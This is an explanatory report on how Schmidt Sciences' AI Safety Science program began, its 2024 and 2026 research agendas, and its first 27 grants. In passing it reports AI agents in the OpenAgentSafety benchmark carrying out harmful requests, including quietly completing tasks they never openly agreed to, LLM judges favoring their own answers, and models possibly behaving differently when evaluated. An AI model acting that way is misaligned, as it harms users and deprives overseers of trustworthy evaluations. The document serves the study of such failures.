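# Origins of Schmidt Sciences' AI Safety Science program

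## How the program began after the split from Schmidt Futures

Schmidt Sciences' AI Safety Science program gives grants for technical research on the safety of AI systems. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy Schmidt founded Schmidt Sciences, a nonprofit research funder, in 2024. Its staff drafted a research agenda for the program in September 2024 and announced the program on 11 February 2025, with $10 million and a first group of 27 projects. The program is now called Science of Trustworthy AI.

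Several terms recur in the program's documents. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to produce and process language. Many of these models cost more than $100 million to develop, according to the Siebel School's *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety*, a University of Illinois notice about two of the first grantees. Few university researchers can therefore build their own. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running software or browsing the web, as well as answering questions. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks used to score and compare AI systems. Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or misbehave.

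### Schmidt Futures and the new organization

The Schmidts were already large donors when they created Schmidt Futures in 2017. In the Schmidt Ocean Institute's *Eric and Wendy Schmidt Announce New $1 Billion Philanthropic Commitment*, a press release about a later pledge, they put their giving to that point at more than $1 billion, through a family foundation and several other bodies, some focused on the ocean. Schmidt Futures funded basic research as well as scholarships, fellowships, technology policy work, and help for people who had fled Afghanistan and Ukraine.

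Stuart Feldman, the chief scientist of Schmidt Futures, told a National Academies meeting in January 2020 that the organization had "a mandate to take risks on people and their ideas" and preferred exceptional people with limited track records (Feldman, 2020, *Schmidt Futures*). He also said it was young and prepared to start programs and change them as it learned. Three years later, Semafor similarly reported that Schmidt Futures backed research that might have a large effect but had no business model that would interest venture capitalists (*Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt to launch AI science moonshot*).

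In 2024 the Schmidts moved the scientific part of this work into an organization of its own. They wrote that Schmidt Sciences had "evolved from the core science work achieved at Schmidt Futures", and they listed five areas for it:

- AI and Advanced Computing
- Astrophysics and Space
- Biosciences
- Climate
- Cross-Science Programs, which the organization now calls Science Systems

At least two existing programs moved to Schmidt Sciences. One was Schmidt Science Fellows, which had helped researchers work outside their own discipline since 2018. Schmidt Sciences described the program as its own initiative when it presented the 2024 fellows. The other was AI2050, the Schmidts' fellowship program for AI researchers. Schmidt Sciences (2024) named 25 new AI2050 fellows in December 2024.

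Schmidt Sciences' *FAQs* describe the organization as a limited liability company with charitable tax status and a subsidiary of the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation. Its science work came from Schmidt Futures, but Schmidt Futures is not its legal parent. The *FAQs* also include a rule on grantees' overhead costs that covers any funding Schmidt Sciences "recommends from any source". This wording suggests that its staff can choose grants that another entity pays for, though it doesn't show which entity paid for the safety grants.

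### The people

Feldman, who had overseen the science at Schmidt Futures, became president and chief scientist of Schmidt Sciences after the split. Mark Greaves also moved from Schmidt Futures, where he ran AI2050, according to The Org's *Mark Greaves*, an entry in a third-party staff directory. He is now executive director of AI and Advanced Computing, the part of Schmidt Sciences that houses the safety program. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Mark Greaves*, he previously set up and ran large AI research programs for the US government at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. Before that, he directed work on knowledge systems at Vulcan, the company that managed the assets of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, where his teams built systems such as textbooks that could answer questions.

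Michael Belinsky led the safety program at its launch. He had been a principal at the Bridgespan Group, a consultancy, where he advised foundations, impact investors and nonprofits on strategy. Before that he co-founded Instiglio, a social enterprise that designs impact bonds, in which investors pay for a social program up front and a funder repays them if the program reaches measured targets. SCAI's *Michael BELINSKY* (2025), a biography from the Singapore Conference on AI, credits him with leading the team behind India's first impact bond, which paid for girls' primary education. His degrees are in economics, government and public policy.

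So none of the three had made a career in AI safety research. Feldman and Greaves knew how to run science programs, and Belinsky knew how foundations work. Their backgrounds are relevant to the program's early documents, which treat AI safety as a field that a science funder could help to build. Schmidt Sciences published the 2024 agenda without naming its writers, but the text cites many recent machine learning papers, so somebody who knew that literature well worked on it. A specialist later took over the program. According to Schmidt Sciences' *James Fox*, Fox came to lead it after a doctorate in technical AI safety at Oxford and a period as research director of the London Initiative for Safe AI, a research centre.

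### From AI2050 to the launch

The Schmidts' AI philanthropy predates the safety program by several years. In 2022, while Schmidt Futures still ran their science work, they launched AI2050 with $125 million over five years for research on making AI beneficial. Safety was one of AI2050's many concerns.

Eric Schmidt made a commitment to safety research specifically the following year, under his own name. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had set up in July 2023, announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million. Reuters' *Microsoft, OpenAI-backed AI safety forum names first director, plans advisory board* (2023) dates the announcement to 25 October 2023. The Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* lists the four companies as funders alongside four philanthropic partners: the Patrick J. McGovern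 Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, the investor Jaan Tallinn, and Eric Schmidt. The Forum gave only the total, so Schmidt's share is unknown.

Earlier in 2023, the companies had pledged at the White House to make it easier for outsiders to find and report weaknesses in their systems, and the Forum presented the fund as part of keeping that pledge. The fund would support independent researchers at universities, research institutions and startups, mainly to develop new ways of evaluating and red-teaming the most capable models, particularly for dangerous capabilities. A separate organization, the Meridian Institute, would administer it.

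By the fund's first grant round, Schmidt Sciences had replaced Eric Schmidt on the list of donors, which was otherwise unchanged. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* lists Schmidt Sciences, as does the Forum's current page about the fund, *AI Safety Fund*. The Forum did not explain the change. The simplest reading is that Schmidt Sciences took over a commitment that its founder had made before it existed. If so, the organization had a stake in AI safety research almost from its first day, and its staff did not start from nothing when they designed their own program.

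The two efforts overlap a good deal, since both pay outside researchers to improve the testing of AI systems. But the agenda for the Schmidt Sciences program left out red-teaming and catastrophic risks, which were among the main subjects of the Forum's fund. Perhaps the staff left them out because the fund already covered them. This is a guess, since they didn't mention the fund when they explained the exclusions.

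It is unclear when in 2024 the new organization began. The Schmidts' launch announcement is undated, and Schmidt Sciences gives only the year of its founding. The Org's directory entry lists Greaves as an executive director there from February 2024, which would put the start early in the year. This is weak evidence, partly because the entry gives his title from that month as head of the AI and Advanced Computing Institute, while an October 2024 copy of his staff page, *Mark Greaves*, still lists him as executive director of AI2050. The entry may combine his later title with his starting date. February is a plausible opening date, but these sources don't confirm it.

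The earliest of the program's own documents is Schmidt Sciences' *SAFE-AI* (2024), a five-page draft agenda from September 2024 whose full title is "Safety Assurance through Fundamental Science in Emerging AI". It argued that nobody yet had a sound scientific basis for testing whether an LLM is safe. *SAFE-AI* referred throughout to "the program" as something that already existed. It set out what the program would and would not fund, and anticipated later stages in which some of the excluded work might become relevant. It also asked "proposers" to think about how to fix the safety problems that their tests might uncover. This wording suggests that the program had already been approved.

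The newest paper in the agenda's references, a study of why it is hard to predict what larger models will be able to do, appeared in June 2024. So the agenda must have reached its September form some time that summer, within months of the new organization's founding.

Schmidt Sciences publicly announced the program on 11 February 2025 in *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025), after its staff had already chosen the 27 projects. The staff had designed the program in 2024, before "reasoning" models, which spend extra computation working through a problem before they answer, became the field's main interest, so they had to add that subject with a second round of grants in the spring of 2025.

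The program kept its original aim after its name changed. In February 2025 Schmidt Sciences described the goal as "well-founded, concrete, implementable technical methods" for testing and evaluating LLMs. That November, in *Braver, Newer Science* (2025), Suhas Mahesh of Schmidt Sciences listed the program as "Trustworthy AI" and described its goal in the same words. The current program page, *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, describes a broader goal that includes controlling risks as well as measuring them.

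### How the first grantees came in

There is no public record of how Schmidt Sciences found candidates, collected proposals and chose 27 of them between September 2024 and February 2025. There is no known open call for the first round, and the February announcement includes the names of prominent grantees but no account of how they came to apply.

The limited evidence is mixed. Schmidt Sciences generally seeks out grant opportunities itself and refuses unsolicited proposals, though it occasionally runs open calls. An invitation-only first round would fit that policy. It would also match the Frontier Model Forum's fund, which gave its first grants to researchers it had approached and left open calls for later rounds. The first group also included very well-known people whom a funder would think of without advertising, among them Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, and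 Zico Kolter, who sits on OpenAI's board.

However, the agenda's remarks to "proposers" imply that some researchers used it to write proposals. In February the staff also said that they planned "additional calls for proposals", which suggests there had already been one. Perhaps the most likely explanation is that an earlier call went only to selected researchers, but this is an inference from a few words.

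Schmidt Sciences' second round was a documented competition. Staff opened it on 13 March 2025 and held three online question sessions. In *Safety in the Inference-Time Compute Paradigm* (2025), Schmidt Sciences asked anyone eligible for an outline of up to 500 words by 30 April. It would invite some applicants to write full proposals in May, for projects of up to $500,000 starting in the third quarter of the year. The process was to take roughly four to six months from opening to first projects. The gap between the September agenda and the February announcement was about five months, which is long enough for a similar competition, so the timing is consistent with either route.

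No one on the staff appears to have published an account of who first proposed the program. Feldman, Belinsky and Eric Schmidt all gave statements for the launch, but they talked about why the work was needed. Grantees' universities don't identify the person either. Carnegie Mellon University's *Kolter joins new $10M AI Safety Science program* credits Schmidt Sciences as an organization with starting it. Belinsky is the obvious candidate, because he led the program at launch and Schmidt Sciences' *Mike Belinsky* lists designing AI programs among his duties. But the idea could have come from Feldman or Greaves, or from the founder, who had funded AI safety research before the program existed.

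## What the 2024 agenda meant by a science of AI safety

In its SAFE-AI agenda, Schmidt Sciences described AI safety as "not a well-defined term". Researchers had not agreed which properties a safe LLM should have, so it was unclear what to prove or measure. The staff loosely described the field as dealing with AI behavior that might cause harm and with techniques to prevent that harm.

Most of the argument concerned benchmarks. Researchers had published a number of safety benchmarks by 2024, but the scientific basis for them was rarely clear, so a good score was hard to interpret. As models improved, they also quickly reached near-maximum scores. GSM8k, a set of grade-school math problems that OpenAI released in 2021, is an example from outside safety. By June 2024 the top models scored over 95% on it (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance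 on Grade School Arithmetic*). So even a developer who ran every available test could not tell whether an LLM was safe.

The staff's remedy was to look for general principles of testing. They hoped that researchers who understood how data, training and fine-tuning shape a model's behavior could derive tests that would work for many models, including later ones. The agenda explained why such principles would be useful but gave no evidence that they exist.

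The staff divided the work into nine questions in three groups:

| Group | Questions |
| --- | --- |
| Assurance | How much confidence can a test justify? What makes a benchmark good? How can testers detect contamination, meaning test questions in a model's training data? |
| Generalizability | Do results carry over to larger or later models? Do proofs about one AI agent hold for a group of agents? How useful are tests that only rank models against each other? |
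| Automated testing | How can testers build safe but realistic environments for agents? Can LLMs grade other LLMs accurately? Could testing run without people? |

A shorter, applied part of the agenda was about building better benchmarks, especially for problems that kept LLMs out of education and healthcare, such as inaccuracy, deception and breaches of privacy.

### Assurance: a guarantee for one image

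Schmidt Sciences cited *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) as an example of what researchers could already guarantee. The paper proved how far an attacker can alter an image before a certain kind of classifier might change its answer.

Randomized smoothing works with any image classifier. The user makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies all of them and takes the most common answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and p a lower bound on the probability of the most common answer. That answer then stays the same for every change to the image smaller than

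R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels at least 90% of the noisy copies "cat". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so R is about 0.64. The formula works because a change to the image shifts the whole distribution of noisy copies. In the worst case, a change of size d lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.9 to Φ(1.28 − d/0.5). A change of size 0.3 could lower it to about 0.75. A change of size 0.64 could lower it to 0.5, and beyond that another label could become the most likely.

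A radius of 0.64 doesn't cover much. An attacker could reach that limit by changing one pixel by about 163 of the 255 brightness steps, 1,000 pixels by about 5 steps each, or all 50,176 pixels of a 224-by-224 image by less than one step each. The certificate also covers only a single image, and it doesn't show that "cat" was the right answer.

Certifying an image also takes a lot of computation. For photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, Cohen and colleagues needed 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds per image, and still allowed a 0.1% chance that the certificate was wrong. With σ at 0.5, their classifier labeled only 57% of the test images correctly with no attacker, and it gave a correct answer with a certified radius of at least 1.0 for 37%.

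Nobody has a comparable formula for most safety properties of an LLM. Two requests can differ by one word and still call for opposite responses, so a small distance between inputs means much less than it does for images. The 2024 agenda acknowledged that complex safety properties were out of reach.

They still were in 2025, according to *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation (NSF) workshop that Rajeev Alur organized at the University of Pennsylvania that February. The participants criticized much robustness research for its narrow and artificial assumptions, since rain and fog, as well as tiny changes to pixels, can affect images from real cameras. They also thought strong bounds on LLM behavior were difficult to achieve in practice.

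### Contamination: a new test to check an old one

A test gives little assurance if the model has already seen the answers. To measure this, Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI had people write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8k, without help from any LLM, and kept them private. A model that had memorized GSM8k should do worse on the new set, called GSM1k.

The comparison is fair only if the two sets are equally hard, so the team checked this. Annotators shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, other annotators solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. Two models whose training data predated GSM8k did about equally well on both sets.

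Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems. It dropped at almost every model size in the Phi and Mistral families, while the strongest models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, showed little or no drop.

Memorization seems to explain only part of the drops. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8k tended to have larger drops, but the relationship was loose. (The paper gives a value of 0.36, in one place as a rank correlation and elsewhere as its square.) The Llemma models had a few GSM8k problems in their training data but showed hardly any drop. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers trained on similar problems, or released whichever version of a model scored best. Phi-2, which lost 6%, still solved over half of the new problems.

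The agenda cites this paper for the claim that better performance "can simply be due to memorization", but the paper supports a slightly weaker claim, that memorization inflates some models' scores.

By 2026 the program's staff saw the problem more broadly. On the current program page, Schmidt Sciences complains of tests that are easy to "train to", which developers can do even if no questions leak. The program's new agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), calls for evaluations that stay valid when developers explicitly optimize for them. It also raises the possibility that models behave differently when they are being evaluated, a problem that new questions alone would not fix.

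### Generalizability: from small models to large ones

University researchers need to know whether their results on small or open models predict the behavior of larger ones. Two of the 2024 papers the agenda cited give different impressions.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, were optimistic. They collected benchmark scores for 77 public models from 21 families and found that three underlying quantities accounted for about 97% of the variation. They interpreted these as general ability, reasoning and programming. Within a family, each quantity S rises with the logarithm of the computing power C that went into training:

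S = θ log C + ν

The constants θ and ν differ between model families, but all families share the same S-shaped curve relating ability to performance on a harder task. One family may need more computing power than another to reach a given level of ability, but at that level their models should do about equally well on the task.

To test this, the team fitted curves to 47 weaker models and used the curves to predict the results of 30 stronger ones. The predictions were accurate even for tasks on which ability had seemed to appear suddenly at a certain model size. The team also predicted GPT-4's scores on two agent benchmarks from the scores of weaker models. This was a more limited test, because they held out only two models for one benchmark and one for the other.

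In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examined why such predictions often fail by following multiple-choice scores through each step of their calculation. On the ARC Challenge science benchmark, the log-probability of the correct answer tracked training compute closely (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to 40% when the team counted only the probabilities of the listed choices, and fell further when they marked each answer right or wrong.

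Scores on multiple-choice questions are hard to predict because a researcher has to predict the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the correct one. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 on a question with four choices. It gets the question right if the three wrong answers share the other 0.6 equally, but wrong if one of them has all of it.

These results are compatible. Ruan and colleagues predicted a model's total score on a task from its scores on other tasks, while Schaeffer and colleagues started from computing power and looked at individual questions. Ruan and colleagues also got poor predictions when they used computing power alone.

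However, both teams mostly studied capability, and safety may not follow the same curves. *We have no science of safe AI*, an undated report by Janků, Reddel and colleagues for the Centre for Future Generations, cites a finding that about half of commonly used safety benchmarks closely track general capability. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, has an 81.2% correlation with capability. For MACHIAVELLI, which tests for manipulative or harmful behavior, the correlation is −49.9%. Scaling laws for capability might well extend to benchmarks like TruthfulQA, but those benchmarks are the least informative about safety as a separate property.

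The question remained open in 2026. Schmidt Sciences says on its program page that mitigations "do not generalize reliably across model families", and its new agenda includes scaling laws for safety as one of its research topics.

### Automated testing: models that grade models

According to the agenda, only automated tests could keep up with systems so large, varied and quick to change. In practice, one LLM often grades another's answers. The agenda cited *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which tested three such judges for bias.

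They gave each judge two similar answers to compare, then swapped the order and asked again. GPT-4 reached the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. They also took 23 answers containing lists and added a reworded copy of the list to each. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 8.7% of the time. GPT-4 and Claude-v1 also seemed to favor their own answers, but the team had too little data to be sure. Even so, GPT-4 agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

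Models have improved enormously since then, but researchers still find these biases. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reports that models judging images and text are sensitive to order and length, and tend to favor their own answers. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, offer a partial explanation for this self-preference. They had ten LLMs judge selections from a shared pool of story constraints, so that writing style could not reveal the source of each selection. The judges did not favor their own selections when these were unlabeled, but they gave higher scores to selections labeled with their own name, even if the label was false. Hiding the labels may therefore reduce the bias, at least where style doesn't reveal the author.

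A more serious problem for safety testing is that supplying the missing definition may have little effect on automated judges. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 LLM judges and found that they seldom changed their evaluations when given a definition of safety that differed from their prior. An automated judge may therefore apply its own standard to both a hospital and a school, even if the two need different ones.

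### What the program would not fund

The agenda excluded five kinds of research, at least for the time being:

- Red-teaming, whether by people or by automated methods. The staff considered it "good and important" engineering, but not basic science.
- Socio-technical research, including ethics, policy and governance. Schmidt Sciences expected to support this through separate grants, as would other funders.
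- Conventional formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification. The staff doubted that it could yet establish interesting safety properties of the largest LLMs, and the British research agency ARIA already planned to fund it. They made an exception for certified robustness, the type of guarantee that randomized smoothing provides.
- New methods for improving safety, such as better fine-tuning or ways to make a model forget what it has learned. The staff gave no direct reason, but they expected some of this work to grow out of the research on testing.
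- Catastrophic risk, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that copy themselves or acquire resources. The staff gave no reason at all.

The exclusion of catastrophic risk is the hardest to reconcile with the rest of the agenda. If nobody can tell whether an LLM is safe, that matters most where the possible harm is greatest, and general testing principles should apply there too.

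### Was the diagnosis right?

Other groups came to similar conclusions. Janků and colleagues write that the current approach to safety "leans more toward engineering than science", and that it fixes known problems instead of making systematic predictions. Participants in the 2025 NSF workshop found no single definition of safety and no guarantees for today's models.

They disagreed about what to do next. Janků and colleagues focus on large-scale harm and want governments to act, for example by making developers liable for damage. The workshop participants made formal methods central, while Schmidt Sciences excluded most of them. Their agreement on the diagnosis is also weaker evidence than it might seem, because many of the participants already held NSF grants for safety research and so had an obvious reason to conclude that the field needs more of it.

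A skeptic could object that useful safety engineering need not wait for theory, and could cite examples from the agenda's own sources. Zheng and colleagues dealt with the effect of answer order by running the judge twice, once in each order, and counting a win only if the verdicts matched. In a small test of math grading, GPT-4 accepted wrong answers in 14 of 20 cases, but in only 3 of 20 when given a reference solution. Neither fix required understanding how LLMs work. Theory may also take a long time to become useful. Six years after the paper on randomized smoothing, researchers still had no strong bounds for LLMs.

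The best reply comes from image classifiers, where stronger attacks broke many defenses that had seemed to withstand earlier ones, as Cohen and colleagues note. Without a proof, a tester knows only that particular attacks failed. Repairs to LLM judges have a similar weakness. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 some examples of good judgments, its consistency rose from 65% to 77.5%, but they warned that "high consistency may not imply high accuracy". *Judging the Judges* (2026) adds that the bias toward length varies between model families, so a correction for one company's models may not work for another's.

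The objection is right that engineers can make progress now, and Schmidt Sciences never claimed otherwise. The reply explains why nobody knows how far that progress extends. On balance, the agenda's account of the problem has held up better than its proposed solution. Testers still lack a general way to establish that an LLM is safe, but researchers have not found the durable principles, and Schmidt Sciences still calls the science "nascent".

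### The 2026 agenda

In its 2026 agenda, Schmidt Sciences extended the criticism from tests to how developers build AI systems. The staff wrote that frontier AI development "resembles alchemy more than a mature science" because developers add data and computing power, train for longer and hope that good properties emerge.

The new agenda centers on misalignment, a mismatch between what a system reliably steers toward and what people intend. The staff describe two ways it can arise. The training objective may fail to capture what people want, or many behaviors may satisfy the objective during training and the model may learn one that goes wrong in new conditions. For example, a model could learn to seek users' approval instead of being helpful, and the difference might not show until a user wanted to hear something false.

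The staff also became more specific about tests, which they want to measure the intended property, predict behavior in real use, and remain informative under pressure to score well. The 2024 agenda already included the question of how benchmarks relate to future behavior, so these criteria refine the original program.

The program now funds methods for improving safety, which is its clearest change from 2024. The staff want interventions that change what a model learns, not only what it outputs. They had expected such work to become relevant eventually, so the change fits the original plan. The program still excludes safeguards that filter a model's inputs and outputs.

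Schmidt Sciences also dropped the blanket exclusion of catastrophic risk. It now rules out direct tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, if they require security clearance or access to dangerous materials. This suggests that the 2024 exclusion was at least partly practical. It also invites research on rare but severe failures, agents that collude, and the oversight of systems more capable than their human supervisors.

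The limit on red-teaming is also looser. The staff still exclude searches for jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards, if the work has no connection to the basic science of robustness. But they now ask which red-teaming methods produce informative results. Formal verification is no longer on the list of exclusions, although the staff don't call for it by name. They still exclude policy and governance.

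## What the first 27 grants paid for

Schmidt Sciences awarded about $10 million to 27 projects, an average of roughly $370,000 each. It later put the total at "more than $10 million". The program also gave grantees computing power from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and access to OpenAI's models through its API, which lets other software send requests to the models.

The average grant is less than half a percent of the $100 million that a large model can cost, so the extra help mattered. But API access usually only lets researchers send prompts and read the answers. Those who need to look inside a model or retrain it have to use an open model or train a smaller one, and their results may not carry over to frontier models, a problem the agenda also raises.

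Schmidt Sciences limited second-round grants to $500,000 per project, but its February announcement of the first round gives no limit. Ohio State's *Event Recap* reports a $500,000 award for AI safety research to Huan Sun, Yu Su and Zhiqiang Lin, who share a first-round project, and this seems to be their first-round grant. The same limit may have applied to the first round, though one grant is weak evidence.

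### How the projects matched the agenda

Schmidt Sciences lists the 27 titles without sorting them by the agenda's questions. The table gives a rough sort based on the titles alone, and several projects could reasonably go in a different row.

| Group | Projects | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assurance | 9 | "A Conformal Safety Assurance Framework for Large Language Models"; "What Counts as Contamination?" |
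| Generalizability | 8 | "A Meta-analysis Approach to Understanding LM Capabilities"; "Multi-Agent AI Safety via Dynamic Games" |
| Automated testing | 5 | "Robust LLM-based Scoring of Agent Alignment"; "Multiagent-Based T&E Environment Construction" |
| No clear fit | 5 | "Formal Verification of Software"; "Formalizing Prompt Injection Defenses" |

The conformal project looks closest to the agenda's goal of measurable confidence. Conformal methods use known examples to set a threshold that keeps the error rate on new examples below a chosen level. The guarantee holds only if the new examples resemble the old ones, which is hard to ensure when people use a system in unexpected ways.

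Two projects study contamination. One aims to detect it by studying a model's internal computations. The other examines what should count as contamination. For example, training on problems similar to GSM8k's might give a model a real skill or just prepare it for the test.

AI agents are more prominent in the grants than in the agenda's questions. Only two of the nine questions were specifically about agents, but 12 of the 27 titles mention them, and five of those are about systems of several agents. No title is obviously about tests that only rank models against each other, although the agenda had a question on them.

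### What some of the grantees proposed

Zico Kolter's project is about adversarial transfer, which Carnegie Mellon University describes as attacks on one AI model also working on others. In 2023, he helped show that people could get around the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Google Bard. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Zico Kolter*, he will look for the origins of transfer by training a collection of LLMs. Training his own models presumably lets him control what they have in common, which he couldn't do with commercial models.

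If attacks transfer because companies train on much the same data, a company might protect its model by using different data, but that wouldn't help if the cause is something in the way all LLMs learn. The project is one of the clearest examples in the cohort of research meant to find a cause and not just produce a score.

Schmidt Sciences' announcement also named Arvind Narayanan of Princeton as a grantee. The published list doesn't match titles to people, but "Five Nines of Reliability for AI Agents" fits his group's later work. Engineers use "five nines" to mean 99.999% reliability. If an agent must get 100 steps right in a row and its errors are independent, it will finish the task only about 37% of the time with 99% reliability per step. With five nines per step, it will finish about 99.9% of the time.

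Yoshua Bengio proposed "quantitative safety guardrails" that would reduce risks as well as detect dangerous capabilities (Schmidt Sciences, *Yoshua Bengio*). His project is almost certainly the one whose title describes an LLM-derived guardrail as a step toward "a Cautious Scientist AI".

Sun, Su and Lin are working on agents that operate a computer for a user, for example by managing files or browsing the web. According to Ohio State's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025), they want to defend these agents against adversarial attacks. (Sun leads one project in the $10 million initiative, not the whole initiative as the headline says.) The team will also build a virtual environment for testing, according to *Yu Su* (Schmidt Sciences), so the project combines a defense with the kind of realistic test environment that the agenda called for.

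### Projects that the agenda seemed to rule out

Several grants seem to conflict with the agenda's list of exclusions, most clearly Daniel Kang's. The agenda excluded catastrophic risk and gave "cyber-security capabilities" as an example. Kang told the Siebel School that his project was "related to creating benchmarks of cybersecurity capabilities of AI agents". Schmidt Sciences' *Daniel Kang* describes two sets of benchmarks that measure how well agents can break into web deployments.

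The project appears to breach the limit as written, because the staff had excluded this subject and made no exception for measurement. One could still argue that a website break-in is seldom a catastrophe and that the agenda called for better benchmarks.

It is less clear whether Bo Li's grant fits the agenda, which excluded new methods of automated red-teaming. Li planned a virtual environment with "advanced red teaming algorithms" for evaluating AI systems and agents. However, the Siebel School also reports that the project focuses on how much access to a model different levels of evaluation require. This is a basic question about testing, because someone who can only send prompts may miss problems that are visible inside the model. The grant fits the agenda if Li uses red-teaming to answer that question, but not if the main product is a better set of attacks.

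"Formal Verification of Software" is consistent with the agenda, despite its title. The agenda's doubts about formal verification concerned proofs about LLMs themselves, which are much harder than proofs about programs that LLMs write. The work appears to be Evan Miyazono's project at the nonprofit Atlas Computing. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Evan Miyazono*, he and a partner will build an AI tool that helps people write and check formal specifications, which are exact statements of what a piece of code must do. These specifications would help test code that AI systems write.

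The agenda also excluded new methods for improving safety, yet six of the 27 titles mention a guardrail, a defense, or the mitigation or elimination of a risk. Most of these could be the remedies that the staff expected to come from research on testing. Bengio's project is harder to explain this way because its main purpose is mitigation. "Tracing and Eliminating Harmful Capabilities Across Model Generations" is also borderline, since the agenda specifically excluded making models forget what they have learned.

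The exclusion of ethics, policy and governance is the only one with no apparent exception among the 27 grants. One title mentions "Morally Guided Decision-Making", but the rest of the title suggests technical work on how models reach decisions.

Schmidt Sciences does not seem to have explained any of these choices. It had promised in the agenda to revisit the exclusions, so the staff may have changed their minds before February. They did loosen the written rules soon afterwards. The second call made improving LLM safety part of the program's goal. It excluded catastrophic risk and formal verification only when they were unrelated to the call's subject, and its exclusion of red-teaming mentioned only work done by people.

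The staff most likely treated the exclusions as a guide to their priorities and made exceptions for proposals they liked. That is a sensible way to run a small program, but it can deter applicants who take the list literally. A researcher who read in September that cybersecurity capabilities were out of scope might never have proposed a project like Kang's.

### OpenAgentSafety, a paper from the cohort

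The clearest published result of the first round is *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025), which has the same name as one of the 27 projects. The paper acknowledges support from the AI Safety Science program and from DARPA, the US defense research agency.

The team, mostly at Carnegie Mellon, gave agents real tools inside a sealed environment: a web browser, a file system, a command line and a messaging program. They ran local copies of websites for sharing files and managing code, and used other LLMs to play colleagues and customers, some with bad intentions. They wrote 80 tasks by hand, had GPT-4o produce variations, and checked all 356 resulting tasks themselves. In one task, a fired employee asked the agent to make a private code repository public, and several models did.

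The team graded each run in two ways. A script checked whether anything harmful had happened, such as the deletion of a protected file. GPT-4.1 then read the agent's reasoning and actions to catch unsafe attempts that had failed. By GPT-4.1's count, the seven models acted unsafely in 49% (Claude Sonnet 4) to 73% (o3-mini) of the tasks in which they reached the risky part. OpenAI supported the program, and its o3-mini still had the highest rate. All seven models date from 2024 or 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models.

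Some of the findings may remain useful after the scores are out of date. Claude Sonnet 3.7 acted unsafely in 85.7% of tasks where everyone meant well and the danger lay in the task itself, compared with 30% of tasks where the user had malicious aims. Its training to refuse bad requests evidently didn't teach it to notice other hazards, a gap that a test made up only of malicious requests would have missed.

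The results also show why a safety test has to separate caution from incompetence. GPT-5 acted unsafely in 53% of the tasks where it reached the risky part, compared with 63% for DeepSeek-R1. But DeepSeek-R1 failed more often before reaching that part. Over all tasks, the order therefore reverses, and the rates work out to about 34% for GPT-5 and 32% for DeepSeek-R1.

The most useful result for the agenda may be that the grader, GPT-4.1, probably undercounts unsafe runs, which would make the published rates too low. Two human experts reviewed 100 of GPT-4o's runs and, after excluding those they considered early failures, judged about 90% of the rest unsafe. Across the whole benchmark, also excluding early failures, GPT-4.1 judged 66% of GPT-4o's runs unsafe. It tended to miss cases in which an agent never openly agreed to a harmful request but carried it out anyway. The human check covered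 only GPT-4o, so the ranking of the models could also be wrong if the grader's errors vary between models.

OpenAgentSafety is mainly another benchmark. Its lessons about hidden hazards and early failures could apply to other tests, but they come from only seven models run in a single agent framework.

*SoSBench* (2025), a benchmark of safety alignment in six scientific domains, may also be a product of the program. Its acknowledgments include "Schmidt Science" in a long list of funders but don't mention the program, and none of the 27 grant titles clearly matches it.

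### Related work by the grantees

Two other papers by first-round grantees come closer to general principles, but neither has a confirmed link to the program's money. The first, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which Kang co-wrote, credits the funder Open Philanthropy and the computing provider CloudLab but doesn't mention Schmidt Sciences.

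"Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks" sets two conditions for a sound test of an agent. An agent should be able to complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested, and the grader should report success if and only if the agent completed the task. The paper turns these conditions into a checklist and applies it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven failed the first condition and seven failed the second.

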